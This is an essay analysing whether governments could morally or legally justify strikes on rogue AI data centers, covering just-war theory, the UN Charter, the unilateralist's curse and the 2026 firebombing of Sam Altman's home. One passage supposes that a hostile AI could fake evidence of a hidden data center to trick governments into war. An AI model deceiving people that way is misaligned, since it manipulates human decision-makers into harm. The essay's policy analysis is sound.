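Other governments would probably treat a strike on North Korea as a precedent. David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), considered what would happen if every state were allowed to attack whenever fighting now seemed better than fighting later. India and Pakistan would each have a right to attack the other. During the Cold War, either superpower could have justified a first strike if it saw a temporary advantage. Governments would act on guesses about what a rival would intend years later, which even the rival's leaders might not know.

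Permission to attack early would also create some of the danger it was meant to address, because if two rivals both had it, each would have a new reason to fear the other. Luban borrowed an image from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which a man has to shoot his rival in self-defence to stop the rival from shooting him in self-defence.

Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, thinks this problem is more serious than Luban allowed. When states expect one another not to attack first, each is safer waiting, which makes waiting safer for the others. Once they accept early attacks, each has more reason to attack first, which makes waiting more dangerous for the others. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who will try to kill regardless of what anyone does, since threatening them can't make them more hostile. A hostile superintelligence might fit that description, but the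 government of the bombed country would still respond.

Luban did allow preventive war against rogue states, which he defined as militaristic states with an ideology that approves of violence, a record of using it, and a growing ability to threaten others. He reserved this right for the threatened state. If Saddam Hussein had been building nuclear weapons, Iran or Israel might have had a case for attacking Iraq, but the United States would not have.

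These limits do not work well for AI. Extinction threatens every country, so every government could claim to be the victim. A careless laboratory in a peaceful democracy could be as dangerous as one in North Korea, but Luban's exception would not cover it. He also excluded threats whose seriousness does not come from the target's deliberate acts. He warned that without such limits, a state that emitted large amounts of greenhouse gas could become a legitimate target.

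Someone who defends the data-center strike has to explain why AI is different from greenhouse gases. One explanation is that a single strike might remove much of the danger, whereas bombing one country's power stations would barely affect the climate. Another is that the attackers have already given up large training runs, so they would not be bombing North Korea for something they were still doing.

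### Changing the facts

The second explanation fails if there is no ban. McMahan points out that the Bush administration justified attacking Iraq by citing its banned weapons, its recent wars and its threatening language, all of which critics could also attribute to the United States. If American and Chinese companies were still training larger systems than North Korea's, North Korea could use the same argument to justify bombing them.

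A strike without a ban would also achieve very little. Yudkowsky wrote that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, because everyone would still die, just slightly later. He was arguing against attacks by individuals, but the same argument applies to a government that bombs one of many laboratories.

If the ban is restored and the chance of catastrophe is lowered from 50 percent to 1 percent, with the other assumptions unchanged, the strike would on average save 41 million lives and still cause 500,000 deaths. It would remain proportionate until the chance of catastrophe fell to about one in 8,000. This test therefore gives little protection from strikes to a country too weak to start a very large war.

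Blum and Luban offer a better restraint, arguing that no state may demand zero risk for itself at other people's expense. They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that people who insist on much more protection from foreign enemies than from disease or environmental hazards are probably judging the risk irrationally. By this standard, a government could hardly justify bombing another country for running a 1 percent risk of extinction if it let its own laboratories run the same risk. It would at least be consistent if it had already banned the work at home, at great cost to its own companies.

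Even if analysts think the building is equally likely to contain AI chips or a bank's servers, the expected benefit of a strike still far exceeds the expected harm. But an inspection could show which it is, so bombing the site before asking for one would not be a last resort. A refusal would be suspicious but not proof, since governments also refuse inspections to protect ordinary military secrets.

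The attackers may also misjudge the retaliation. During the Cuban missile crisis, some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb Cuba. They didn't know that Soviet tactical nuclear weapons were already there.

The calculation changes most if the data center is in Russia or China. Suppose a strike there has a 30 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills five billion people. The expected loss is 1.5 billion lives. If the site has a 50 percent chance of ending humanity, a strike that removes half that risk is still proportionate, but one that removes a tenth is not, because it saves only about 410 million lives in expectation. China could rebuild, so the lower figure may be more realistic. The case for the strike then depends on small differences between guesses that nobody can check.

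### The escalation objection

One critic of the 2023 essay explained the danger by reversing the threat. In the critic's scenario, Xi Jinping announces that AI is about to kill everyone and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb data centers in Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply at less than 1 percent.

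American leaders would suspect a bluff. They would also worry that giving in would bring more ultimatums, from China and from any other country that saw the tactic work. Compliance might then make war more likely than refusal would. The United States might instead hide its data centers and speed up its AI research, neglecting safety in the rush, in the hope that AI could defend it against nuclear weapons. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or attack a nuclear power.

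On this view, the threat of a strike raises the risk of nuclear war now in order to avert a later danger that many people doubt. It might also increase that later danger by making the threatened country more desperate.

The critic recognised that Yudkowsky wanted an international agreement, not a sudden demand from one country, but argued that if a nuclear power could not be persuaded to join, the alliance would be in China's position. The critic also thought it wrong to bomb a small country such as Uganda, under a treaty it had never signed, for building an AI to cure a disease.

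Another argument is that a strike might not be necessary. Governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war would also spend billions or even trillions on making AI safe, and they could cut a holdout off from chips, trade and the internet. The chance of catastrophe might then be much lower than it is now, which would weaken the case for a strike. The critic added that if a hostile AI already existed, it could use false evidence of a hidden data center to trick governments into a war. A human intelligence service could do the same.

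This objection is hard to dismiss when the data center is in a great power. It is weaker for a strike on North Korea, which could not hope to win a war against the United States and China together. The reversed example also leaves out reciprocity, since China gives up nothing in it. Americans might react differently if China had already ended its own large training runs and admitted inspectors. Funding safety research would not help if an illegal training run finished first. The critic conceded that the proposal might make sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, thought catastrophe almost certain.

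### When does a clear threat keep the peace?

Defenders answer that the alliance would threaten strikes so that it never had to carry them out. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky wrote that lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided," as it is for people who know they can pay their taxes and be left alone. To show how an unclear warning can fail, he cited the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic messages himself and took them as conciliatory.

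Nuclear deterrence relies on a similar idea. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* quotes Walzer's reluctant defence of it: "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it." Bombing a data center would be a far smaller evil than destroying cities, so threatening to do it is easier to defend, at least if no nuclear war follows.

But clear threats sometimes fail. Israel had said repeatedly that it would treat the closing of the Straits of Tiran as a cause for war, and Nasser closed them anyway. A threat is most likely to work on a government that believes it, controls the project, and values the project less than what it would lose by refusing. The government must also expect to be safe if it complies.

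The risk of war is the chance that a country defies the threat of a strike, multiplied by the chance that the strike then starts a war. If North Korea would defy the threat 10 percent of the time, and a strike would start a war 10 percent of the time, the risk is 1 percent. If a great power would defy it 80 percent of the time, and a strike would start a war 30 percent of the time, the risk is 24 percent. The defenders' argument is therefore much stronger when the target is a weak country than when it is a strong one.

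Once a country has built a data center despite the threat of a strike, carrying out the threat can no longer deter that country from building it, so the strike itself has to be proportionate. The attackers can still count the deterrent effect on other countries that might build one. But concern for credibility could justify carrying out almost any threat, even one that was foolish to make.

### How sure must a government be?

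Expert estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from under 1 percent to near certainty. Other uses of force usually require better evidence. McMahan describes women who killed violent husbands in their sleep because they reasonably believed that their lives would soon be in danger. Courts rejected their claims of self-defence, even when they agreed that the belief was reasonable, because no attack was imminent.

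Luban suggests treating an attack as imminent if its probability is above a threshold such as 80 percent. He warns against reaching that threshold by adding up the risk over many years. A 10 percent annual chance of attack becomes an 80 percent chance after a little more than fifteen years, even if the enemy has no present intention of attacking. Someone could make the same mistake with AI. A 2 percent annual risk of catastrophe adds up to about a one-in-three risk over twenty years, but that figure does not show that a particular data center is dangerous now.

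The Bush administration took the opposite approach in 2002, arguing that a greater threat justifies earlier action even when the time and place of the attack are uncertain. President Bush asked the following year since when tyrants had announced their intentions, "politely putting us on notice before they strike." The argument has some merit, since people insure their houses against unlikely fires. But it also let officials treat a lack of evidence as a reason to hurry, and Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction.

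A government should have strong evidence for the facts about the site, including whether it exists, what chips it contains and how large a training run it could support. It can reasonably accept weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because nobody can offer comparable proof of that and a government that waited for it would never act.

An estimate of the risk from a data center should count every step that leads to extinction. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the site is real, a 50 percent chance that it is large enough to train a superintelligence, a 30 percent chance that the training run produces one, and a 90 percent chance that the superintelligence kills everyone. If each figure assumes the previous steps, the overall chance of extinction is about 12 percent. Someone who is almost certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone could therefore still doubt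 that this data center will cause extinction.

Governments also have to decide whose estimates to use and how to combine them. Suppose half the experts say 1 percent and half say 90 percent. The ordinary average is about 46 percent, while another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 23 percent. With the numbers used above for Russia or China, a strike that removed half the risk would be proportionate only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 37 percent. The strike would therefore be justified under the first method but not the second, and a government that already wanted to attack could choose the method that gave the higher number.

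A safer approach is to ask whether the strike would still be justified if the less alarmed experts were right. With the numbers used here, the expected benefits of the strike on North Korea would outweigh the harms even if the risk of extinction were 1 percent, but those of a strike on Russia or China would not. It would also help if the United States and China had both given up their own projects, since that would be good evidence that they sincerely feared the danger, though they could still be mistaken. Luban notes that after a preventive war begins, nobody will ever find out whether the original fear was correct.

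### Civilians and shared data centers

The laws of war limit what can be attacked, however good the cause. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, attackers may strike an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A dual-use object, such as a bridge that both soldiers and civilians cross, can meet this test. Attackers must still take precautions to spare civilians, and the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

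A data center whose AI might end the world fits these rules badly. If civilians run it for science or profit, it may contribute nothing to military action, and preventing an accident is not a military advantage in the ordinary sense. The attackers would have a better case if North Korea's army ran the site or planned to use the AI as a weapon. Otherwise they would need a new rule or a very broad reading of the existing ones.

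A secret North Korean site would probably provide few services to the public, but a commercial data center might store hospital records, process payments and route emergency calls, possibly for other countries too. Attackers should count the deaths they can foresee from the loss of those services, as well as deaths inside the building. They could reduce the harm by cutting the power supply or warning staff to leave, but a power cut might affect nearby homes, and a warning would give the owners time to move the chips.

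A ban could make a proportionate strike easier by moving lawful AI clusters to registered sites, away from any secret one. But a government could hide illegal chips beneath a hospital. That would violate its duty to protect its civilians, but the attackers would still have to include the expected harm to patients when judging whether a strike was proportionate.

If they could destroy the chips only by killing those patients, they might appeal to what Walzer called a supreme emergency. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) summarises this as the idea that a nation fighting a just war may be permitted to attack enemy noncombatants indiscriminately if this is necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. People sometimes cite the British bombing of German cities in the early 1940s as an example.

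Extinction is certainly a grave enough threat, but the attackers would also have to show that it was imminent and that nothing else would prevent it. Governments have made such claims too easily. When Germany invaded neutral Belgium in 1914, its chancellor told parliament that "necessity knows no law," although Germany had other ways to defend itself and its survival was not at stake.

Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the question of whether an enemy could use the same exemption. If the United States may kill patients in North Korea to stop a training run that it believes will end the world, China could claim the right to do the same in California.

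## Who could rightfully order a strike?

Even if a strike on a data center were necessary, proportionate and likely to work, whoever ordered it would still need the right to do so. A man who correctly believes that his neighbour is making poison doesn't become a judge, and governments have accepted a similar restriction on themselves. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay left the decision to an alliance of willing countries without explaining where the alliance would get its authority.

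### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any other state's territory or political independence. The Charter allows two exceptions. States may defend themselves, alone or together, if an armed attack occurs, and the Security Council may authorise force to deal with a threat to the peace.

The ban on force also covers threats, so Yudkowsky's plan could be illegal even if no strike took place. He wanted the allies to announce in advance what they would destroy, so that nobody would defy them. Lawyers generally hold that a state may not threaten force it could not legally use, so if the strike would be illegal, the announcement would be too.

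An AI treaty can't make it legal to strike a country that refuses to sign. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't bind an outside state without its consent. The members could refuse to sell the outsider chips, since states are mostly free to choose their trading partners, but their agreement couldn't make its data center illegal. A rule can become binding on outsiders as custom if nearly all states follow it and regard it as law, but that usually takes years, and a state that objects from the start may stay exempt. The UN Charter also takes priority over any treaty that conflicts with it, so a clause permitting strikes on outsiders would not protect the attackers in court.

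### Self-defence and the Caroline

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty permits strikes on the grounds of self-defence. The usual test for acting before an attack comes from an incident in 1837. Canadian rebels were using an American steamer, the Caroline, to carry ammunition into Canada, and British forces burned the ship and killed two men. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." According to Opinio Juris' *The Other Carolines* (2020), people have since cited his words both to condemn Germany's invasion of Norway and to justify the broad view of self-defence in the War on Terror.

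The Caroline case resembles a strike on a rogue data center in one respect, which is that Britain acted on the territory of a country that was not attacking it, because of what other people were doing there. But a ninety-day training run leaves plenty of time for deliberation, and the allies would want to strike before it began. If they waited until the need was "instant," the developers might already have finished the model and copied it.

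The United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), the report of a panel that Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed in the year of the Iraq invasion, sets a somewhat looser test. A threatened state may act if an attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it, and the response is proportionate. Brookings' *Pushing the UN to Act When It Must* notes that some governments doubt the law allows even this.

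Both tests concern an attack, and a laboratory that loses control of its AI has not attacked anyone in the ordinary sense. The allies could answer that the AI would be the attacker, or that being killed by recklessness is as bad for the victims as being killed on purpose. That is a reasonable argument for changing the law, but a government could use the changed law against any dangerous activity within another country, such as research on deadly viruses.

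### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council may act against "any threat to the peace," even if no one has attacked, and it decides for itself what counts as one. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which no government had deliberately caused. The United Nations panel considered the Council "fully empowered" to deal with every kind of security threat that concerns states, and a Stanley Center account of a policy discussion suggests that the Charter's wording was meant for "gathering storms." A project that might kill everyone could therefore qualify if the Council's members believed the danger was real.

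A Council resolution against large training runs would also bind countries that had rejected the AI treaty, because UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council set a partial precedent in 2004, when it required all states to outlaw helping private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If sanctions failed or were clearly going to fail, the Council could authorise an airstrike.

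The 2004 panel wrote that, for any danger not yet imminent, good arguments for preventive action "should be put to the Security Council" (quoted in *U.N. Panel Rejects Bush Stance on Military Action*). It opposed letting states act alone because the world is "full of perceived potential threats" and allowing one state to do so would mean allowing every state.

The UN Security Council can authorise force only if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and all five permanent members agree. The UN Charter requires a country to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute, but not from votes on force. Permanent members could therefore block authorisation where it would matter most: the United States could veto a strike on California, and China could veto one on Shenzhen or North Korea.

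But the veto is meant to disable the Security Council when the great powers are in sharp conflict, which is when a vote for war would be most dangerous. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) quotes the scholar I. L. Claude, who compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit." A strike on a data center in Russia or China is the kind of action the veto is meant to stop.

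An illegal act can still be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane draw this distinction about NATO's war over Kosovo in a later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*. They think the Security Council has the right to decide on force but not the sole right, and that states may try to create something better if the Council repeatedly fails at one of its main tasks, obstructs others who attempt it and is unlikely to improve. They were thinking of massacres such as the one in Rwanda, which the Council failed to stop. The Council has no comparable record of failure on AI, but a permanent member would predictably vote against bombing its own laboratories. A defender of the strike can use this argument, but then has to describe the better institution.

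### Could China bomb an American data center?

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked its defenders whether they would support bombing an American data center if China and Russia adopted the ban and the United States refused. That scenario is less far-fetched now that President Trump has rejected international regulation of AI.

At least two of the people who answered said yes. One compared the American project to secret work on a virus that kills everyone it infects. He thought other countries would have the right to destroy the laboratories if the United States ignored most of the world's pleas to stop. The other, an American, would support the strike even if the data center was in a populated area and many people died, because he considered American AI researchers a bigger threat than Russia.

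These answers are consistent, but few American officials would give them. An official who claims the right to bomb a data center in North Korea but denies China the right to bomb one in California has to name a relevant difference. He might say that the United States is a democracy, so its people have consented to the risk. But an AI disaster would also kill Chinese and Russian citizens, who have no vote in American elections. He might also say that American laboratories are more careful. They may be, but without inspections China would have to trust his word, and he wouldn't accept the same assurance from North Korea.

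A better way to distinguish the cases is by the size of the coalition. A ban joined by 180 countries has more authority than one joined by two. This standard would protect the United States in the example, but it would also forbid the United States and China from striking anyone until most of the world had joined them. Another possible standard, which China and Russia would meet, is that the attackers must have given up their own large training runs.

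A defender could accept that the rule also exposes American laboratories to attack, and even welcome this, since it gives the United States a reason to stop. But if any government that has adopted a ban and is sincerely afraid may strike, the world's safety depends on every such government judging the danger correctly.

### When any government can act alone

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain why letting each government decide for itself is a bad arrangement even if they all mean well. Suppose several actors can each do something that affects everyone, and each acts if it estimates that doing so would do more good than harm. The actor with the highest estimate then decides for the rest, and that estimate is likely to be too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated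 what the object was worth.

If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be beneficial, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose five governments can bomb a particular data center, and the strike would do more harm than good. If each government independently has a 10 percent chance of thinking otherwise, and acts on that judgment, the probability that at least one bombs it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. With nine governments, it is about 61 percent.

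Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto produces the opposite error, using the Security Council as their example. If all five must agree, the government most pessimistic about a strike can block it. The table compares the rules, assuming each government also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial strike.

| Rule for five governments | Chance that a harmful strike goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial strike does not |
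|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Someone who fears extinction above everything else still has a reason to prefer the majority rule to acting alone. A mistaken strike could start a nuclear war, and a government that finds itself the only one in favour has evidence that it has overestimated the danger. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such a government may keep its opinion but should leave the decision to the group, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought." If no vote is possible, it should ask whether a majority would agree, or demand a much larger margin of benefit before acting. The same person also has a reason to oppose a unanimity rule, because a single government could then block a strike that would have prevented extinction, and that mistake would be as irreversible as a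 war.

The numbers hold only if governments make their mistakes independently. In practice they share intelligence and read the same experts. If all five rely on the same false report, a vote won't catch the error.

It also matters who votes. The simplest choice is the governments able to carry out the strike, but some countries may lack bombers because they decided long ago that they didn't want to attack anyone. Leaving them out would bias the vote towards striking. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the possibility of including everyone the act would affect, which here is the whole world.

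They concede that history does not clearly support deference, because dissidents who ignored their peers have often done good. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. But publishing a document is very different from bombing a foreign country, and the benefits of dissent in science and politics are weak evidence about the effects of lone military strikes.

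The unilateralist's curse also applies to AI developers. If building a superintelligence would be a disaster, and each of ten laboratories has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. The argument against a frightened government striking alone is therefore also an argument against a confident laboratory building alone, and it supports making both decisions collectively.

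### Answering for a mistake

In 2004, Buchanan and Keohane proposed rules meant to allow some preventive force without letting governments judge their own cases. A state that wanted to attack would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the Security Council. It would agree in advance to let an impartial body investigate afterwards whether its claims had been accurate and its force proportionate, and it would face sanctions if the body found against it. States that had opposed the attack would face the same review, with penalties if they had blocked a justified attack. If the Council said no, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

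Buchanan and Keohane also considered how to make a superpower pay. It could put assets in escrow before the attack, as was done in the 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. The Security Council could also agree beforehand to treat votes on the investigation as procedural, so that they could not be vetoed. Buchanan and Keohane thought the case for such rules would be even stronger if Iraq's banned weapons never turned up.

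An AI coalition could meet some of these conditions. It could show other governments its satellite images and records of chip sales, though it might have to withhold technical details that would help someone build a dangerous system. After a strike, investigators could count the wrecked servers and work out how large a training run they could have supported. The attackers would forfeit their deposit if the building turned out to be a bank's data center.

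MIRI's draft treaty would need a different reviewer, because it would have the United States and China review their own strikes. The two countries could instead give the review to countries without a seat on the treaty's council and put money or chips in escrow. It is doubtful that they would accept this arrangement, but nothing about AI makes it impossible.

The harder problem is that investigators could check the facts about the site but not whether the AI would have killed everyone. The penalties for opponents would not work, because if a government blocks a strike and everyone dies, nobody is left to punish it. The scheme would therefore discourage false alarms but not false reassurance, which someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs would consider the worse mistake.

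The democratic coalition doesn't fit either, because it would exclude China. Buchanan and Keohane later became sceptical of the idea themselves. They expected Russia and China to see it as a military alliance against them. They also noted that in one prominent version the democracies would promise not to use force against one another.

Buchanan and Keohane came to prefer that a state consent beforehand to intervention on its own territory. A fragile democracy could authorise chosen partners to send troops if someone overthrew its government by force. Signatories to an AI treaty could similarly agree that others may destroy an illegal cluster on their soil. A strike on a cheating member would then have a much better basis than a strike on a country that never joined and so never consented. But Buchanan and Keohane let a legitimate government withdraw its consent whenever it likes, and a government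 planning a secret AI project would withdraw before it began.

Some scholars reject the whole approach. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) is a moral critique of the original proposal, and *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2020) has "folly" in its subtitle. One reason for doubt is that even a perfect review of the danger would not answer McMahan's question of what the target has done to lose its protection against attack.

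### Whose consent?

Many people say they are worried about AI or want to restrict it. In a 2023 poll, 46 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, 64 percent of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody ever should.

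People can support a ban without supporting the bombing of those who break it, just as they can want heroin to be illegal and still oppose airstrikes on Afghan poppy fields. If half of the 64 percent would accept a strike on a country outside the treaty, that would be 32 percent of Americans. Americans also can't consent on behalf of people who live near the target or within range of retaliation.

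The 2025 public statement against superintelligence made "strong public buy-in" a condition of ending its proposed ban. It would be odd to require the public's agreement before building superintelligence but not before starting a war to prevent it.

Under MIRI's draft, the two governments on the council represent about a fifth of the world's population, and one of them does not hold competitive national elections. The UN Security Council is more inclusive. Its five permanent members can't authorise force without the support of at least four elected members, and it invites states that are party to a dispute to join the discussion without a vote. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to "sufficiently suppress" AI development in any country it can't win over. A country that joins to avoid suppression has consented only in a weak sense.

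The halt they propose could also last for decades. People more readily accept emergency powers that they expect to end soon, and governments are slow to give such powers up. Article 53 of the UN Charter still contains an exception for measures against the "enemy" states of the Second World War. In 2003 the United States and Britain cited a 1990 Security Council resolution, passed to free Kuwait, as legal support for their invasion of Iraq. An AI coalition could reduce this risk by letting its permission to use force expire every few years unless most members renewed it. But then a country could wait for the permission to lapse, and a coalition that believed AI threatened extinction would be reluctant to take that chance.

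Defenders of the strike can fairly reply that nobody consented to the AI project either, and that almost none of the people at risk have had any say in it. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. They also report that Elon Musk has indicated he is taking part in the race because it would happen without him. They add that societies impose strict safety rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely.

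Leaving AI developers alone is not a neutral policy, because it lets them risk everyone's lives. Sovereignty protects a country's right to run its own affairs, but the survival of people in Kenya or Brazil is not one of those affairs. A country that allows its companies to take this risk therefore can't simply dismiss foreigners' objections as interference.

But on this reply, everyone on Earth has the same complaint, so it can't explain why the United States and China in particular should act on it. The countries at risk, deciding by vote, would have a better claim to speak for everyone, even without the Security Council's approval. The bombers would also be imposing a risk on people who had not agreed to it, and if they were wrong about the AI, the only real risk would be the one they had created.

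## Does belief in extinction risk justify private violence?

A private person who attacks an AI company cannot claim to act for a country's citizens, as a government that bombs a data center can, and almost everyone in the debate condemns such attacks. Some critics think that a belief in extinction leads to them anyway, because anyone who truly expected AI companies to kill everyone, including his own children, would try to stop them by force. They conclude that believers who stay peaceful must be insincere and that sincere believers must be dangerous. This argument became much more urgent after the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman.

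### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house. It briefly set a security gate on fire and injured no one. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Prosecutors say he threw the firebomb and then threatened to burn down the headquarters and kill the people inside.

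He faces eight state charges, including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. He also faces two federal charges. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) noted that officials had not said at that point whether Altman was at home during the attack.

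Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama wrote about humanity's "impending extinction," carried a list of AI executives and urged others to attack them. KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held* quotes a passage they attribute to him, in which he wrote that if he was going to tell others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am sincere in my message." If the passage is genuine, he agreed with the critics that violence is the test of sincere belief.

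His public defender, Diamond Ward, calls the case "a property crime, at best." She says that he is on the autism spectrum, had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger of AI, and was in a mental health crisis. His parents say he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026) reported that an FBI official called the attack planned and targeted. Both accounts could be true, since a person in a mental health crisis can still plan an attack.

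In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They suspected she might have helped him, but the call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

On 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. She also said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

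Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two other people over a gunshot near the house. A local newspaper reported it as an apparent second attack, but OpenAI said it had nothing to do with Altman. The charge was negligent discharge of a firearm, which doesn't suggest that police thought the pair had aimed at him.

Groups that campaign against dangerous AI quickly condemned the firebombing. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, also condemned it. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had heard that PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI, had both rejected the suspect before the attack because of his open interest in violence, but this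 account is secondhand.

### Yudkowsky's case against private violence

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in response to the attack. He starts by admitting that law is backed by violence, and quotes the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's example of a man who won't pay his taxes, is fined, then jailed, and is finally shot by a guard as he escapes. Yudkowsky had also admitted this in 2023, writing that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to acknowledge that politics rests on force. He thought that honest writers should admit that police will jail people who break the laws they ask for, and that the treaties they ask for could lead to war.

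Yudkowsky thinks lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it. In a well-run state, it comes from a few sources, such as the city and the national government, whose rules people can learn. Even when the rules are unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two thirds of his harvest, people know how to avoid something worse. They can't protect themselves this way from a stranger with a private theory about who deserves to die. He thinks this is why most people feel less endangered by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for street violence.

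He then argues that how widely a law must apply depends on whom the product harms. If it harms only customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave the matter to them and the company. Cigarette smoke harms bystanders, so a city or country can make its own rules. A superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet. Expelling every AI company from a city would make it no safer if a data center in Iceland could still build a superintelligence, so he concludes that the ban has to cover the whole world.

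A private attack can't do that. Yudkowsky expects that Google would replace Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he decided to shut it down. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one company, others would buy the chips it would have bought. No single researcher has an essential secret, because someone else would make the same discovery a few months later. Preventing the construction of a coal-fired power station at least keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, but Yudkowsky thinks stopping one AI developer mostly changes who builds the superintelligence.

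Being certain of the danger therefore doesn't justify violence that wouldn't reduce it. Yudkowsky asks how certain a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before killing puppies, and answers that no degree of certainty is enough, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. In the earlier expected-value test, an act prevents nothing if *s*, the share of the risk it removes, is zero, however high *p* is.

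This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity. In 1945, some people believed that nuclear war would eventually follow if every country acquired nuclear weapons. They tried to stop the weapons from spreading, which was the only thing that would have helped, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove they meant it.

One commenter thought the puppies were a poor comparison because an attacker sees his target as a cause of the danger. He suggested comparing the attacker to someone who bombs nuclear power plants to end cancer. The bomber associates the plants with the disease but greatly overestimates what destroying them would achieve.

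### What if an attack would work?

The argument from futility rules out only futile attacks. Someone who thought his attack would be effective could accept all of Yudkowsky's reasoning and still conclude that he should carry it out.

Futility is also a matter of degree. A commenter who defended lawful local campaigns pointed out that if Google's laboratory closed while it was leading the race, the world might gain months to pass laws or make progress on alignment. Even Yudkowsky accepts that stopping part of the research would delay extinction slightly.

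The harm an attack does to the cause matters more here than its futility. If, as assumed earlier, a way to make superintelligence safe is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next thirty years, a week's delay raises the chance of finding it in time by about 0.06 percentage points. An attack that caused a week's delay would still make extinction more likely if it reduced the chance of a successful treaty from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. The loss of one executive would probably delay the field by less than a week. Yudkowsky believes that violence has already harmed his side.

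This is a strong practical case against private violence, but many people want a firmer objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also fears that AI will kill everyone, wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that such violence would be immoral even if it were effective. He thinks people on his side often stress that violence doesn't work because nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong, while its ineffectiveness is less obvious. He finds it absurd to treat this emphasis as a confession that they would attack if they expected to succeed. Someone who tells a friend that a bank robbery would fail hasn't shown that he would rob a bank if he had a better plan.

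Still, a commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* explained why the emphasis on terrorism's effects makes people uneasy. Most people expect to hear simply that terrorism is wrong. Someone who argues at length about its effects seems to have abandoned ordinary morality, and listeners can't tell what he might conclude next. The commenter suspected that the usual rules still apply in extreme situations because people most need to trust one another when the world is in danger, but he wasn't confident he could prove it.

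According to the same commenter, Yudkowsky denied on Twitter that he would approve of terrorism if it worked, and referred people to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. The essay argues that evolution made people good at finding noble reasons for harmful acts, so someone who concludes that he must break a basic moral rule for the good of humanity should doubt his reasoning before he doubts the rule.

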